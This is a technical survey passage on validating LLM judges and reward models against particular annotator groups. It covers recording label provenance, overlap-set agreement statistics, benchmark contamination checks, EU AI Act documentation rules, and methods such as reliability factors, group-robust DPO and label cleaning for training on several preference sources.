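In 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models to imitate more expensive judges. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four of these fine-tuned models on each other's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to grade one at a time, and Auto-J to do both. The table gives accuracy on the two comparison tests and correlation with the reference grades on the Prometheus test. For the comparison tests, Prometheus graded each answer separately.

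| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus | 54.2% | 45.3% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

The judges' performance fell most when the task changed from comparing to grading, or the reverse. Among those trained to compare, PandaLM scored 16 points below JudgeLM on JudgeLM's test, but JudgeLM scored less than a point below PandaLM on PandaLM's test.

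GPT-4 supplied the reference labels for JudgeLM's and Prometheus's tests, so GPT-4's 84.2% partly reflects agreement with itself. On the Prometheus test, the small Prometheus model matched GPT-4's earlier grades better than GPT-4 did when Huang and colleagues ran it. They may have used a different version or prompt from the one that produced the grades. Prometheus had learned to reproduce one labelling project's grades very closely, which is useful only to someone who wants that project's standard.

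These judges mostly failed to follow new instructions. Auto-J was 87.4% accurate when asked specifically about toxicity, compared with 87.7% with its original prompt. JudgeLM and PandaLM did not reason before answering, even when prompted to. Adding worked examples to JudgeLM's prompt cut its accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for a single task. A conventional classifier about 20 times smaller than JudgeLM did almost as well on JudgeLM's test (81.3%). However, a safety-specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy on a safety test from 71.8% to 86.9%, so it had not lost all ability to follow new instructions.

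In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), most language models fine-tuned as judges could choose between two long answers but often failed to give a valid reply when asked to grade one answer or pick the best of several. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that every judge it tested lost some accuracy on questions that weren't in its training data.

The criteria may transfer better than the judges. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) turned judging criteria into small computer programs and moved them between datasets. Across 20 transfers, accuracy fell by an average of only 1.6 points. However, the researchers used labels from the new dataset to choose which programs to keep and to set their thresholds. People on different projects may look for many of the same things but weigh them differently.

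### A prompted judge validated against the wrong people

A language model that judges from a prompt alone is not trained on one project's labels, but its developer still needs evidence that it agrees with people, and that evidence always comes from particular people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which popularised the method, compared model judgments with those of 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, and separately with the votes of visitors to a public website. Mahan and colleagues cite the result simply as over 80% agreement with human preferences.

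Jha measured how much the choice of people matters, using an overlap set. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of 10,461 comparisons. On the 2,885 comparisons where each pair of annotators agreed internally, the crowdworkers and experts gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. (The remaining differences involved ties.)

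He then compared the verdicts of three prompted judges with each group's majority label, counting only items on which the judge gave the same verdict when he swapped the order of the answers.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

A developer who validated the first judge against crowdworkers' labels would overestimate its agreement with experts by 6.9 points. When Jha included the items on which judges contradicted themselves, the differences shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three could have been due to chance. The two experts disagreed on half of all items, so their majority label often depended on a tie-breaking rule.

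*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two LLM judges' ratings of summaries with ratings from experts and crowdworkers. Both judges agreed far more with the experts on coherence, consistency and relevance. For consistency, Krippendorff's alpha with the experts was 0.65 for one judge and −0.35 for the crowd. On fluency, both judges and the crowd had negative agreement with the experts. The crowdworkers barely distinguished the four criteria, so they may have misunderstood the task or rated carelessly. A developer can't assume that a judge will always agree more with the same type of annotator, or that a result for one criterion applies to another.

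Combining everyone's labels in the validation set can also hide a failure. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated two groups with different standards. A judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed validation when the larger group supplied most of the labels. By the same logic, a judge that passes may serve the smaller group badly. The paper recommends other versions of its test for developers who want to represent each group.

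### Rewriting the rubric

A prompted judge needs no new training data, so if the target group has different standards, the developer can describe them in the rubric.

The strongest evidence for this comes from *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026). Three people had rated each reply from an online shop's chatbot for toxicity, bias and personalisation. Four LLM judges rated the replies using either a short rubric or the longer guideline that the annotators had used. The guideline improved agreement on toxicity for all four judges. Alpha rose from −0.398 to 0.757 for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and from −0.539 to 0.644 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

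Much of this improvement came from correcting basic errors. The Llama model had partly applied the scale backwards, although the short rubric defined 5 as non-toxic. Simply reversing its scores would have raised alpha to 0.391. The Qwen model had given most replies a 1 or 2. On bias and personalisation, the guideline improved some judges and made others worse.

Janusko and colleagues used human labels to train 32 extra vectors for each judge, which the judge processes as if they were words at the start of its prompt. They kept the judge's own weights fixed. With 9,615 labelled examples, this training produced better agreement than the guideline did for every judge and every quality. They reported whichever of two training set-ups scored better on the test data, so the advantage is slightly inflated.

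Other attempts to improve rubrics also relied on human labels, and their gains were smaller. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) extracted criteria from four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and kept only those on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. This removed criteria such as brevity, which distinguish many answers but predict the preferred answer only about half the time. Judges' accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%. In *SPLICE* (2026), scores from a hand-written rubric had an average correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, and a simple best-of-N search for a better prompt lowered that correlation by 0.049 on average.

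*LLM-Rubric* (2025) found that people used a four-point scale so differently that no single set of rubric scores could match them all. It therefore trained a small network to adjust the judge's scores to each person, which requires ratings from that person.

Rewriting the rubric is therefore worth trying first when the judge has misread the task and the developer still has the annotators' guidelines. It is less promising when the judge is fine-tuned or the target group's standards are not written down. The developer always needs labels from the target group to check whether the new rubric worked. With 200 labelled pairs, the margin of error on an agreement rate near 50% is about 7 points, as large as the biggest gap between experts and crowdworkers in Jha's table. With 800 pairs, it is about 3.5 points.

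## Testing across sources and recording where labels came from

A developer can check a reward model or a judge against the right people only if the labels come with a record of who gave them. With such a record, testing for provenance shift takes six steps:

1. Record for every label who gave it and under what conditions.
2. Have every source label the same overlap set.
3. Compare agreement within each source with agreement between sources.
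4. Train a reward model with one source left out, then test it on that source.
5. Keep all of a person's labels out of training if any of them appear in the test.
6. Report the result for every source, including the worst, beside a target-trained reference.

### Recording each label

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Pseudonymous annotator ID | Holding out whole people, and checking whether someone gives the same answer twice |
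| Vendor | Comparing vendors on the same pairs |
| Guideline version | Separating labels from before and after a change of rules |
| Interface version | Separating ratings from choices, or labels given with and without search tools |
| Date and collection round | Detecting gradual changes in the labels |
| Models that wrote the answers | Testing on answers from a model that is absent from the training data |
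| Any later relabelling | Recovering the original choice after someone swaps, averages or filters labels |

When a language model gives the label, the record should include the model's version, prompt and rubric. A developer who changes a label should keep the old one alongside the new one.

Even a coarse record of who or what labelled each dataset is informative. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) combined about 82,000 preference pairs from seven public datasets and listed the source of each dataset's labels. According to their list, people labelled only 17% of the pairs, GPT-4 labelled 10%, and ArmoRM, an existing reward model, labelled the remaining 73%.

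The list also names the models that wrote the answers, which helped the researchers notice that ArmoRM often scored answers from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones. They attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted up to 0.1 from the scores of the smaller models' answers before selecting pairs.

But one entry per dataset leaves out important details. The list gives "human" as the annotator for WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, although its original labels only record whether a prompt is harmful and whether an answer refuses it. Liu and colleagues turned these labels into preferences using the rule that refusals win on harmful prompts and lose on harmless ones. They then kept only the difficult pairs that an earlier version of their reward model ranked correctly. A full record would include the rule and the filter.

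Researchers have proposed standard ways to document datasets since 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues, includes questions about who collected the data and how they were paid. Bender and Friedman's data statements describe the annotators' backgrounds. Both document a dataset as a whole, but a developer testing across sources needs this information attached to each label.

### Agreement within and between sources

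Suppose a developer has labels from two annotator pools, A and B. For the overlap set, she picks 400 pairs that are in neither pool's training data, and has two people from each pool label every pair independently. Two people from pool A agree on 74% of pairs, two people from pool B agree on 72%, and a person from A agrees with a person from B on 68%. The shortfall in agreement between the pools is

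(74 + 72) / 2 − 68 = 5 percentage points.

The shortfall is the squared difference between the two pools' preference rates, averaged over pairs. For a given pair, let p be the share of pool A that prefers the first answer, and q the share of pool B. Two people from A agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and a person from A agrees with one from B with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Averaging the two within-pool figures and subtracting the between-pool figure leaves (p − q)². A shortfall of 5 points therefore means an average squared difference of 0.05, or a typical difference of about 22 percentage points on a pair. In the earlier example, where 70% of one pool and 30% of the other preferred the short answer, the shortfall would be 0.4², or 16 points.

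The developer also needs to know whether the 5 points could be due to chance. With two labels from each pool, a pair adds 1 to the total if both pools are unanimous but choose opposite answers, and subtracts 0.5 if both pools are split. All other pairs add nothing. If 40 of 400 pairs are of the first kind and 40 are of the second, the total is 40 − 20 = 20, which is 5% of 400. The standard error is then about 1.8 points, so the true shortfall is probably between 2 and 8 points. With only 100 pairs, the standard error would be 3.5 points, and the same result could easily be due to chance.

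*Skywork-Reward-V2* includes a similar overlap set but leaves out the within-source comparison. The team had some of its human-labelled pairs relabelled in several ways and counted how often the new labels matched the originals. The original annotators could use search engines and language models.

| How the pairs were relabelled | Match on objective questions | Match on subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
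| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The 81% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the original procedure would reproduce its own labels. If that rate is 82%, removing the language models made almost no difference, but if it is 95%, removing them made a large difference. The last row also has an advantage because the examples came from the same set of labels used as the standard.

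### Noisy labels or a different standard

Two pools of annotators can have low agreement even if they want the same things, because careless labeling lowers agreement within each pool as well as between them.

Carelessness in only one pool is harder to recognise because it also lowers agreement between the pools. Suppose pool B has the same tastes as pool A but often picks at random, so that agreement is 74% within A and 58% within B. Agreement between the pools would then be about 64%, between the two figures. In the main example, agreement between the pools is 68%, which is lower than the agreement within either pool (74% and 72%), so this kind of carelessness can't explain the shortfall.

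To put a number on this, the developer can subtract the 50% agreement expected from guessing and calculate

(68 − 50) / √((74 − 50) × (72 − 50)) = 18 / 23.0 = 0.78.

The ratio would be 1 if the pools differed only in how randomly they chose. Psychologists use a similar correction, which Charles Spearman introduced in 1904, to estimate how closely two traits are related when the tests for both are unreliable.

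A ratio below 1 could still come from noise if the pools are careless about different things, such as when A rushes through code and B rushes through poetry. The developer can check by collecting five new labels from each pool on the 40 pairs where the pools chose opposite answers. Many of the new majorities will agree if noise caused the conflict, but most will stay opposed if the pools have different standards. She needs new labels because she picked these pairs for their disagreement, some of which was due to chance.

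Another check is the training test suggested earlier for Community Alignment's less-educated annotators. If B has its own standard, a model trained on some of B's annotators should predict the choices of other people in B better than a model trained on A does.

### Leaving out a source and its annotators

An overlap set shows how two known sources differ. To estimate how a reward model will perform on a source it has never seen, the developer can hold out each source in turn. With three sources, she trains on A and B and tests on C, then repeats this for the other two combinations. Because the test sets may differ in difficulty, she should compare each result with that of a reference model trained on the same number of pairs from the held-out source.

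The results might look like this.

| Source left out | Model trained on the other two | Target-trained reference | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 74% | 4 points |
| B | 61% | 73% | 12 points |
| C | 58% | 60% | 2 points |

Accuracy is lowest on source C, but even a model trained on C's own labels does badly there. C's labels may be noisy, or the responses in each pair may be close in quality, so clearer guidelines or several labels per pair would probably help more than extra training data. The serious transfer failure is on source B. An average over the three sources would hide it, so a developer should report accuracy for each source separately and identify the worst.

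Holding out whole annotators, as Verhoeven and colleagues did, also matters for the reference model. If that model had trained on labels from the annotators in the test, its accuracy on B might have been 76% instead of 73%, and the gap would have appeared to be 15 points. The developer should also keep all labels for a given prompt in either training or the test, since several annotators may have judged the same answers.

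Leaving out a source usually changes the prompts and answers as well as the labels. The overlap set can separate these effects because both pools labeled the same pairs, so the developer can score a model trained on pool A's data against each pool's labels. If the model matches 71% of A's labels and 61% of B's, the difference can't come from the prompts or answers.

Three sources provide only three examples of how a reward model performs on a new source, however many preference pairs each contains. If all three came from American vendors, for instance, the results would be a poor guide to performance on data from a vendor in India.

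### Testing whether the gap is real

Suppose the test on B used 400 pairs. If two models with accuracies of 61% and 73% had each been tested on a separate set of 400 pairs, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.61 × 0.39 / 400 + 0.73 × 0.27 / 400) = 0.033,

or 3.3 points. The 12-point gap would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5 to 18.5 points.

But both models judged the same pairs and tend to get the same easy ones right and hard ones wrong. A paired test accounts for this. The counts might be as follows.

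| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Other model right | 214 | 30 |
| Other model wrong | 78 | 78 |

The 292 pairs on which both models were right or both were wrong have no effect on the gap. It comes entirely from the other 108, which the reference won by 78 to 30. The paired standard error is

√(78 + 30 − (78 − 30)² / 400) / 400 = 0.025,

or 2.5 points, and the interval narrows to between 7 and 17 points. Getting the same precision from two separate test sets would take about 680 pairs in each.

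Both calculations treat the 400 labels as independent. If ten annotators gave 40 labels each, one person with unusual tastes could shift many results, so the true uncertainty would be larger than calculated. The developer can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole annotators instead of single labels and recalculating the gap each time. Training each model several times shows how much of the gap depends on random variation in training.

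A gap in accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean a worse chatbot. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 17 reward models to train chat models with PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. Some of the highest scorers did badly, apparently because they were built on a different base model from the chat model or trained on different kinds of prompts. A developer who finds a large gap on source B should therefore also ask people from B to judge the finished chatbot.

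### How records helped to find leaked test questions

A record of sources can also reveal *contamination*, the presence of test items in the training data. *RewardBench* (2024) reused prompts from existing tests and warned that some models might have trained on them. In 2024 Nathan Lambert, one of its creators, found that the training data of several top-ranked reward models overlapped with the benchmark, and he describes the search in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

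Skywork's dataset records the source of every pair, so Lambert could use a script to check each source separately for runs of 7 to 13 words that also appeared in RewardBench's prompts. Lambert traced the problem to Magpie Ultra, a set of prompts and answers generated by Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. This was surprising because Llama had generated the prompts without being shown any examples. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the same prompts, but exactly how they got into the dataset is unknown. In total, 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 items had a match, and about four in five of those were maths or coding problems.

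Liu and colleagues confirmed the overlap with the same script, which flagged 5,402 prompts in their training data. They removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs, leaving 445 flagged prompts, and retrained their two reward models. The smaller model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1, and the larger model's rose from 93.8 to 94.3.

The overlap was therefore real, but there is no sign that it inflated these scores. This may be because the script matched only prompts. The record shows that in Magpie Ultra, Llama wrote the answers and ArmoRM labelled them, so the reward models had not necessarily seen RewardBench's answers or labels. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs trained the models towards preferences that conflicted with the benchmark's. If so, the problem was that the pairs and the benchmark were labelled by different standards, not that the right answers had leaked.

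Other popular training sets had the same problem. The script flagged 15,349 prompts in Preference 700K, a combination of eight public datasets, and 2,394 in Nectar.

#### Lower scores on new prompts

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots. They checked that none of the benchmark's prompts overlapped with 20 widely used tests of chat models. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

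Contamination can't explain the whole drop, because the format changed too. In the original benchmark, a reward model picks the better of two answers, while in most of the new one it picks the best of four. A model that ranks the right answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time would rank it above all three wrong answers only 0.9³ = 73% of the time, if its errors were independent. The new benchmark also covers harder skills, such as following precise instructions.

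Scores on the two versions of the benchmark matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained themselves, which hints that those developers had tuned their models to the first version.

#### When the training data is secret

Skywork's 2024 dataset was public, so an outsider could find the overlap. The company had not released the data behind its next models when Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, questioned their very high scores, so Wang had to look for contamination indirectly.

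The benchmark JudgeBench has 154 knowledge questions with an instruction for the chatbot to repeat the letter of its answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, a change that should not affect which answer is correct. Four Skywork reward models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The fifth, which had also trained on 14 million discarded pairs with swapped labels, lost 13.6 points, or about 21 questions. This suggests that it had adapted to the benchmark's format, though it doesn't prove that the questions were in its training data.

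*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports removing every pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. A stricter search, which also covered the answers and looked for runs as short as five words, found no further contamination. Wang objects that matching words can miss a paraphrased question or a multiple-choice question with reordered options. With a public dataset, other researchers could test for this themselves.

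Some benchmarks rely on developers to disclose their training data. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) excludes reward models from its ranking if they are known to have trained on similar datasets, so a model trained on such data can stay in the ranking if its developer keeps the data secret.

Even if the preference dataset is clean, the underlying language model may have been trained on the test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models no credit for leaked test items. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first place to last, while two of the others lost less than 1.5 points. The correction is harsh, since a model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway.

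### Privacy and cost

Most of these tests require annotator IDs, but the developer doesn't need to know anyone's name. The vendor can use random codes as the IDs without sharing the list that links them to people.

People recorded only by a code can still be identifiable, however. Verhoeven and colleagues count 77 fields of information about each participant in PRISM and 28 in Community Alignment. Just five characteristics with five options each give 3,125 combinations, about twice the number of people in PRISM, so many participants could have a combination that no one else shares. People may also reveal who they are in the prompts they write. *Skywork-Reward-V2* checked for this second risk by scanning the prompts and answers for personal information. The scan flagged about 28,000 pairs, or 0.07%, most of which turned out to be harmless.

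A developer can reduce the risk of annotators being identified by publishing broad age bands instead of exact ages, using new annotator IDs in each dataset, and keeping sensitive details private. Outside researchers could then submit a reward model for testing and receive only the results for each group. Removing the IDs would protect annotators better, but nobody could hold out all of an annotator's labels for testing.

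The overlap set is fairly cheap. It needs 1,600 labels, two from each of two pools on 400 pairs. Skywork's team, which had fewer than 20 annotators, estimated its costs at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair and labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At those rates, the overlap set would cost $160 to $1,120 and take less than a week. However, some of Skywork's researchers labelled pairs without pay, and specialists such as doctors or lawyers would cost far more.

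The target-trained reference costs more because it needs its own training data. Ten thousand labels from pool B would cost $1,000 to $7,000 at the same rates and take about a month. It therefore makes sense to start with the overlap set and pay for a reference only if the pools clearly disagree.

### What EU rules ask about human labels

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including alignment, and mentions "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider".

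For these datasets, the template requires only a prose description, with no separate fields for the vendor, the guidelines, the number of annotators or the collection rounds. It is more specific about labels from AI. A company that trains on another model's feedback must name that model if it is a general-purpose model on the market. A company must also disclose whether it trained on users' interactions with its products, and describe those products. The European Commission limited the detail required partly to protect trade secrets.

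Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before the rule took effect, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Act separately requires technical documentation that companies don't have to publish. A voluntary code of practice provides a form for this documentation that comes closer to covering provenance. The form covers how the company obtained and selected its data, including the "methods and resources used to annotate data", in the version reproduced by Dastra, a data-protection software company. Regulators must keep what they receive confidential, according to another copy of the form, IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form*. Developers of open-source models are exempt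 from this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, according to *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They still have to publish the summary.

Both documents describe the data as a whole, so a company could probably complete them without being able to trace any single label to an annotator, guideline version or collection round.

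## Training one reward model on several sources

A developer who has recorded the source of each label can use that record in training as well as in testing. If the sources differ, she can pool their labels anyway, drop a source, relabel or remove some of its pairs, give some sources more weight, or build the source into the model. The best choice depends mainly on whether the sources differ in how noisy their labels are or in the standard they apply. An overlap set helps to show which.

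Dropping a source makes sense if its labels are close to random or follow a rule the developer has abandoned, such as an old safety guideline. Otherwise it wastes data, because annotators who disagree with other sources about refusals may still give useful labels on code.

### Why a constant for each source does nothing

Suppose one vendor's annotators are stricter than another's. A natural idea is to give each source s its own constant b_s and write the score as r(answer) + b_s. But the same source labels both answers in a pair, so the constant cancels:

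[r(A) + b_s] − [r(B) + b_s] = r(A) − r(B).

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so it gives no gradient for b_s. Letting the constant vary with the prompt doesn't help, because the two answers share the prompt too.

Adding a constant for each source helps with separate ratings, where a strict annotator may have rated A and a lenient one B. For choices between two answers, the constant works only if the developer adds it after the subtraction, as in sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + c_s). If A is always the answer shown first, c_s captures how often a source's annotators pick the first answer out of habit, but not which qualities they prefer in an answer.

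### A reliability factor for noise

A factor that multiplies the difference doesn't cancel:

P(source s prefers A to B) = sigmoid(β_s × [r(A) − r(B)]).

The reliability factor β_s measures how closely a source's choices follow the shared scores. If A scores 1.5 points more than B, a source with a factor of 1 prefers A 82% of the time, a source with a factor of 0.5 prefers it 68% of the time, and a source with a factor of 0 chooses at random. Labels from a source with a small factor have little effect on the scores during training.

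In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate the factors and the scores together, without test questions whose answers are known. Their algorithm alternates between updating the factors with the scores fixed and updating the scores with the factors fixed. Doubling every score and halving every factor would leave all the predictions unchanged, so they also fix the scale of the scores. Their method learns one score for each item in a fixed list, but the same formula works with a neural network that scores new answers.

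A factor can also be negative, meaning the source usually picks the answer with the lower score. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses negative factors to train a reward model for simulated robots. The model learns which experts' labels to use, which to ignore, and which to reverse because they are consistently wrong. Developers do much the same by hand when they flip the choices in HH-RLHF's red-teaming data.

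The data alone can't show which experts are adversarial, because reversing every score and every factor gives the same predictions. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. In synthetic tests that met this condition, their method found the right direction about 99% of the time. It also produced good robot behaviour in cases where training failed if it trusted all the experts equally.

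With human preferences, the same assumption can cause a minority's standard to count as error. In the earlier example of two pools, 70% of pool A and 30% of pool B preferred answer 1. A factor of 1 for A, a factor of −1 for B and a score gap of 0.85 reproduce both rates exactly. Because B's factor is negative, its labels count in favour of answer 1, which most of B rejected, and the score gap is wider than the 0.49 that simple pooling gives.

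A single factor also fits badly when a source disagrees only on some topics. Annotators who agree with the majority about code but not about refusals would get an intermediate factor, which would make them look careless.

### A term that depends on the answer

To represent a different standard, the model needs a source-specific term that depends on the answer:

r_s(answer) = r(answer) + d_s(answer).

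The terms in d_s(A) − d_s(B) don't cancel when the answers differ in something that the source judges differently from other sources. Shejole and colleagues describe an earlier method, BARP, in which each evaluator has a bias for or against items from a particular group. For chatbot answers, that group could be refusals.

Suppose source 1 scores refusals 0.4 points above answers that comply, so refusals win 60% of the time. Source 2 scores them 0.8 points below, so they win 31% of the time. A shared gap of −0.2 plus a source term of +0.6 for source 1 and −0.6 for source 2 reproduces both rates. When neither answer is a refusal, the source terms cancel and both sources' labels help train the shared score.

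The developer then has to decide whose standard to apply when she uses the reward model to train a chatbot. By source 1's standard the refusal wins, and by source 2's it loses. The shared score isn't a neutral way out. Its gap is −0.2 only because the two terms average zero when each source counts equally. If source 1 supplied 80% of the labels and the developer weighted the average accordingly, the shared gap would be

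0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.8 = +0.16,

and the refusal would win. Both versions fit the data equally well. Pooling involves the same decision, but there the outcome depends on how many labels each source happened to supply, and nobody may notice that a decision was made.

A simple way to give a neural network the source is to name it in the prompt. The network in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) is more elaborate. It contains several sub-networks and a gate that picks two or three of them for each rating, based on the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic group. The network then predicts the rating this person would give.

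The design worked best where disagreement followed demographic lines. In the largest of five datasets, 17,172 people had rated texts for toxicity, and the network had the lowest error of any model in every demographic group. On a set of safety ratings, where people disagreed slightly more but their backgrounds predicted little about their ratings, a fine-tuned Llama model did better. Heavy disagreement is therefore not enough reason to model groups. In four of the five datasets, at least 85% of the annotators appeared in both training and test, so those results mostly concern people whose other ratings were in the training data. The network predicts ratings of single texts, and nobody has shown that it would help a reward model trained on pairs.

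### Training for the worst-served source

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pairs, so a source with 5% of the labels has about 5% of the influence. *Group-robust training* instead looks for the reward model that minimises

the largest of L₁, L₂, …, L_k,

where L_s is the average loss on source s's pairs.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to DPO. The algorithm multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where the constant η sets how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A group gains weight for as long as its loss stays higher than the others'. With η = 1, two groups that start with equal weights and have losses of 0.6 and 0.4 have weights of 0.55 and 0.45 after one update.

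The researchers tested a variant of the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They trained a 2-billion-parameter language model, given the country as part of its input, to prefer that country's most common answer over another option. Compared with ordinary training, the group-robust version raised accuracy for the worst-served country and made losses more even across countries. It increased the weight on two countries, the ones on which the model had done worst before preference training.

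Including the country matters because, if the model can't tell pools A and B apart, the best it can do for the worse-served pool is to score both answers equally. Each pool then has a loss of 0.69, the same as guessing. Group-robust training stops the majority's standard from automatically determining the scores, but a single score can't match two opposite standards.

#### Why the noisiest source dominates

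A source can have a high loss because the model fits it badly or because its labels are hard for any model to predict. Group-robust training treats both cases alike, so it can give the most weight to the noisiest source. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes subtracting from each source's loss the lowest loss that any available model could attain on that source. Training then minimises the largest of these differences, called *excess losses*.

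The next table gives an invented example with a careful source and a noisy one.

| | Loss on careful source | Loss on noisy source | Largest loss | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest attainable | 0.45 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Reward model 1 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.17 |

Group-robust training would select model 2, which does 0.01 better than model 1 on the noisy source but 0.13 worse on the careful one. Comparing excess losses would select model 1 instead. In Agarwal and Zhang's example, which estimates averages rather than preferences, this correction reduces the largest excess loss from 0.21 to 0.03.

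The correction can also backfire. In another example from the same paper, with a small constant set to 0.01, one model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90 on two groups, and a second has losses of 0.51 and 0.40. The second looks clearly better because it does almost as well on the first group and much better on the other. But the lowest attainable losses on the two groups are 0 and 0.40, so the largest excess loss is 0.50 for the first model and 0.51 for the second, and the correction selects the first. The loss of 0 is a poor baseline because no acceptable model can reach it; it came from a third model that did terribly on the second group.

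A developer can estimate each source's attainable loss from the held-out loss of its target-trained reference. A small source will have a weak reference, which makes the estimate too high and the excess loss too low, so the source may get less weight than it should.

A high attainable loss doesn't prove that annotators were careless. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) shows that two groups from the same population can have different attainable losses just because one records more information. Similarly, annotators who looked up facts may give labels that are better but harder to predict from the text alone.

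#### Limiting how far the weights can move

In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) combine group-robust training with protection against changes in prompts and labels. Their version of DPO reweights groups, trains on slightly altered representations of the prompts, and allows for some labels being wrong or changing. They report that it performs as well as or better than standard DPO and earlier robust methods across several kinds of shift.

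Their method also limits how far the group weights can move from the groups' shares of the training data. With shares of 80% and 20% and a limit of 0.1, the smaller group's weight can rise to at most 30%. This stops a small, noisy source from dominating training, though its weight can still rise to the limit because the method uses raw losses. Jian and Yang's theoretical guarantee depends on the size of the smallest group. Halving the error bound takes roughly 16 times as many pairs from that group, so changing the weights can't make up for a source with very few labels.

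### Cleaning labels with a committee of reward models

A developer who has no record of sources can't use any of these methods, but can still look for suspicious pairs. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used eight highly ranked reward models to check the human label on every pair in HH-RLHF. None of the models matched the human label on 7% of the pairs, and only one to three did on another 19%.

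The researchers then had three people re-examine a sample. When no reward model supported a label and these annotators agreed with the committee, the cause was a simple labelling mistake in 64% of cases. Red-teaming pairs with low agreement often contained two bad answers. The researchers therefore flipped the labels that no reward model supported, removed red-teaming pairs with one to three supporting votes, and kept the rest. They called this *source-aware cleaning*, where "source" means a cause of unreliable labels, not the people who gave them.

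GPT-4o judged a chat model trained on the cleaned data to be as good as or better than one trained on the original data for 77 of 100 prompts. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but each model had its own test set, and cleaning had removed many disputed labels from the second set. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how well either model predicts the original crowdworkers' choices.

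A later paper, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), compared 13 cleaning methods and found that removing suspicious pairs usually worked better than flipping their labels. The table shows the results when a pair counted as suspicious if a majority of six reward models disagreed with its label. Each figure is the average score that a separate reward model gave to the answers of a chat model trained on the data.

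| Dataset | Not cleaned | Pairs removed | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.001 | 7.287 | 7.010 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 4.253 | 4.028 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 8.478 | 3.179 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 6.834 | 5.458 |

Yeh and Li explain that many flagged pairs had vague prompts or two poor answers, which flipping the labels can't fix. Some flagged labels were already correct. Flipping labels did help with LMArena's votes, but there the researchers had picked out one specific preference to reverse.

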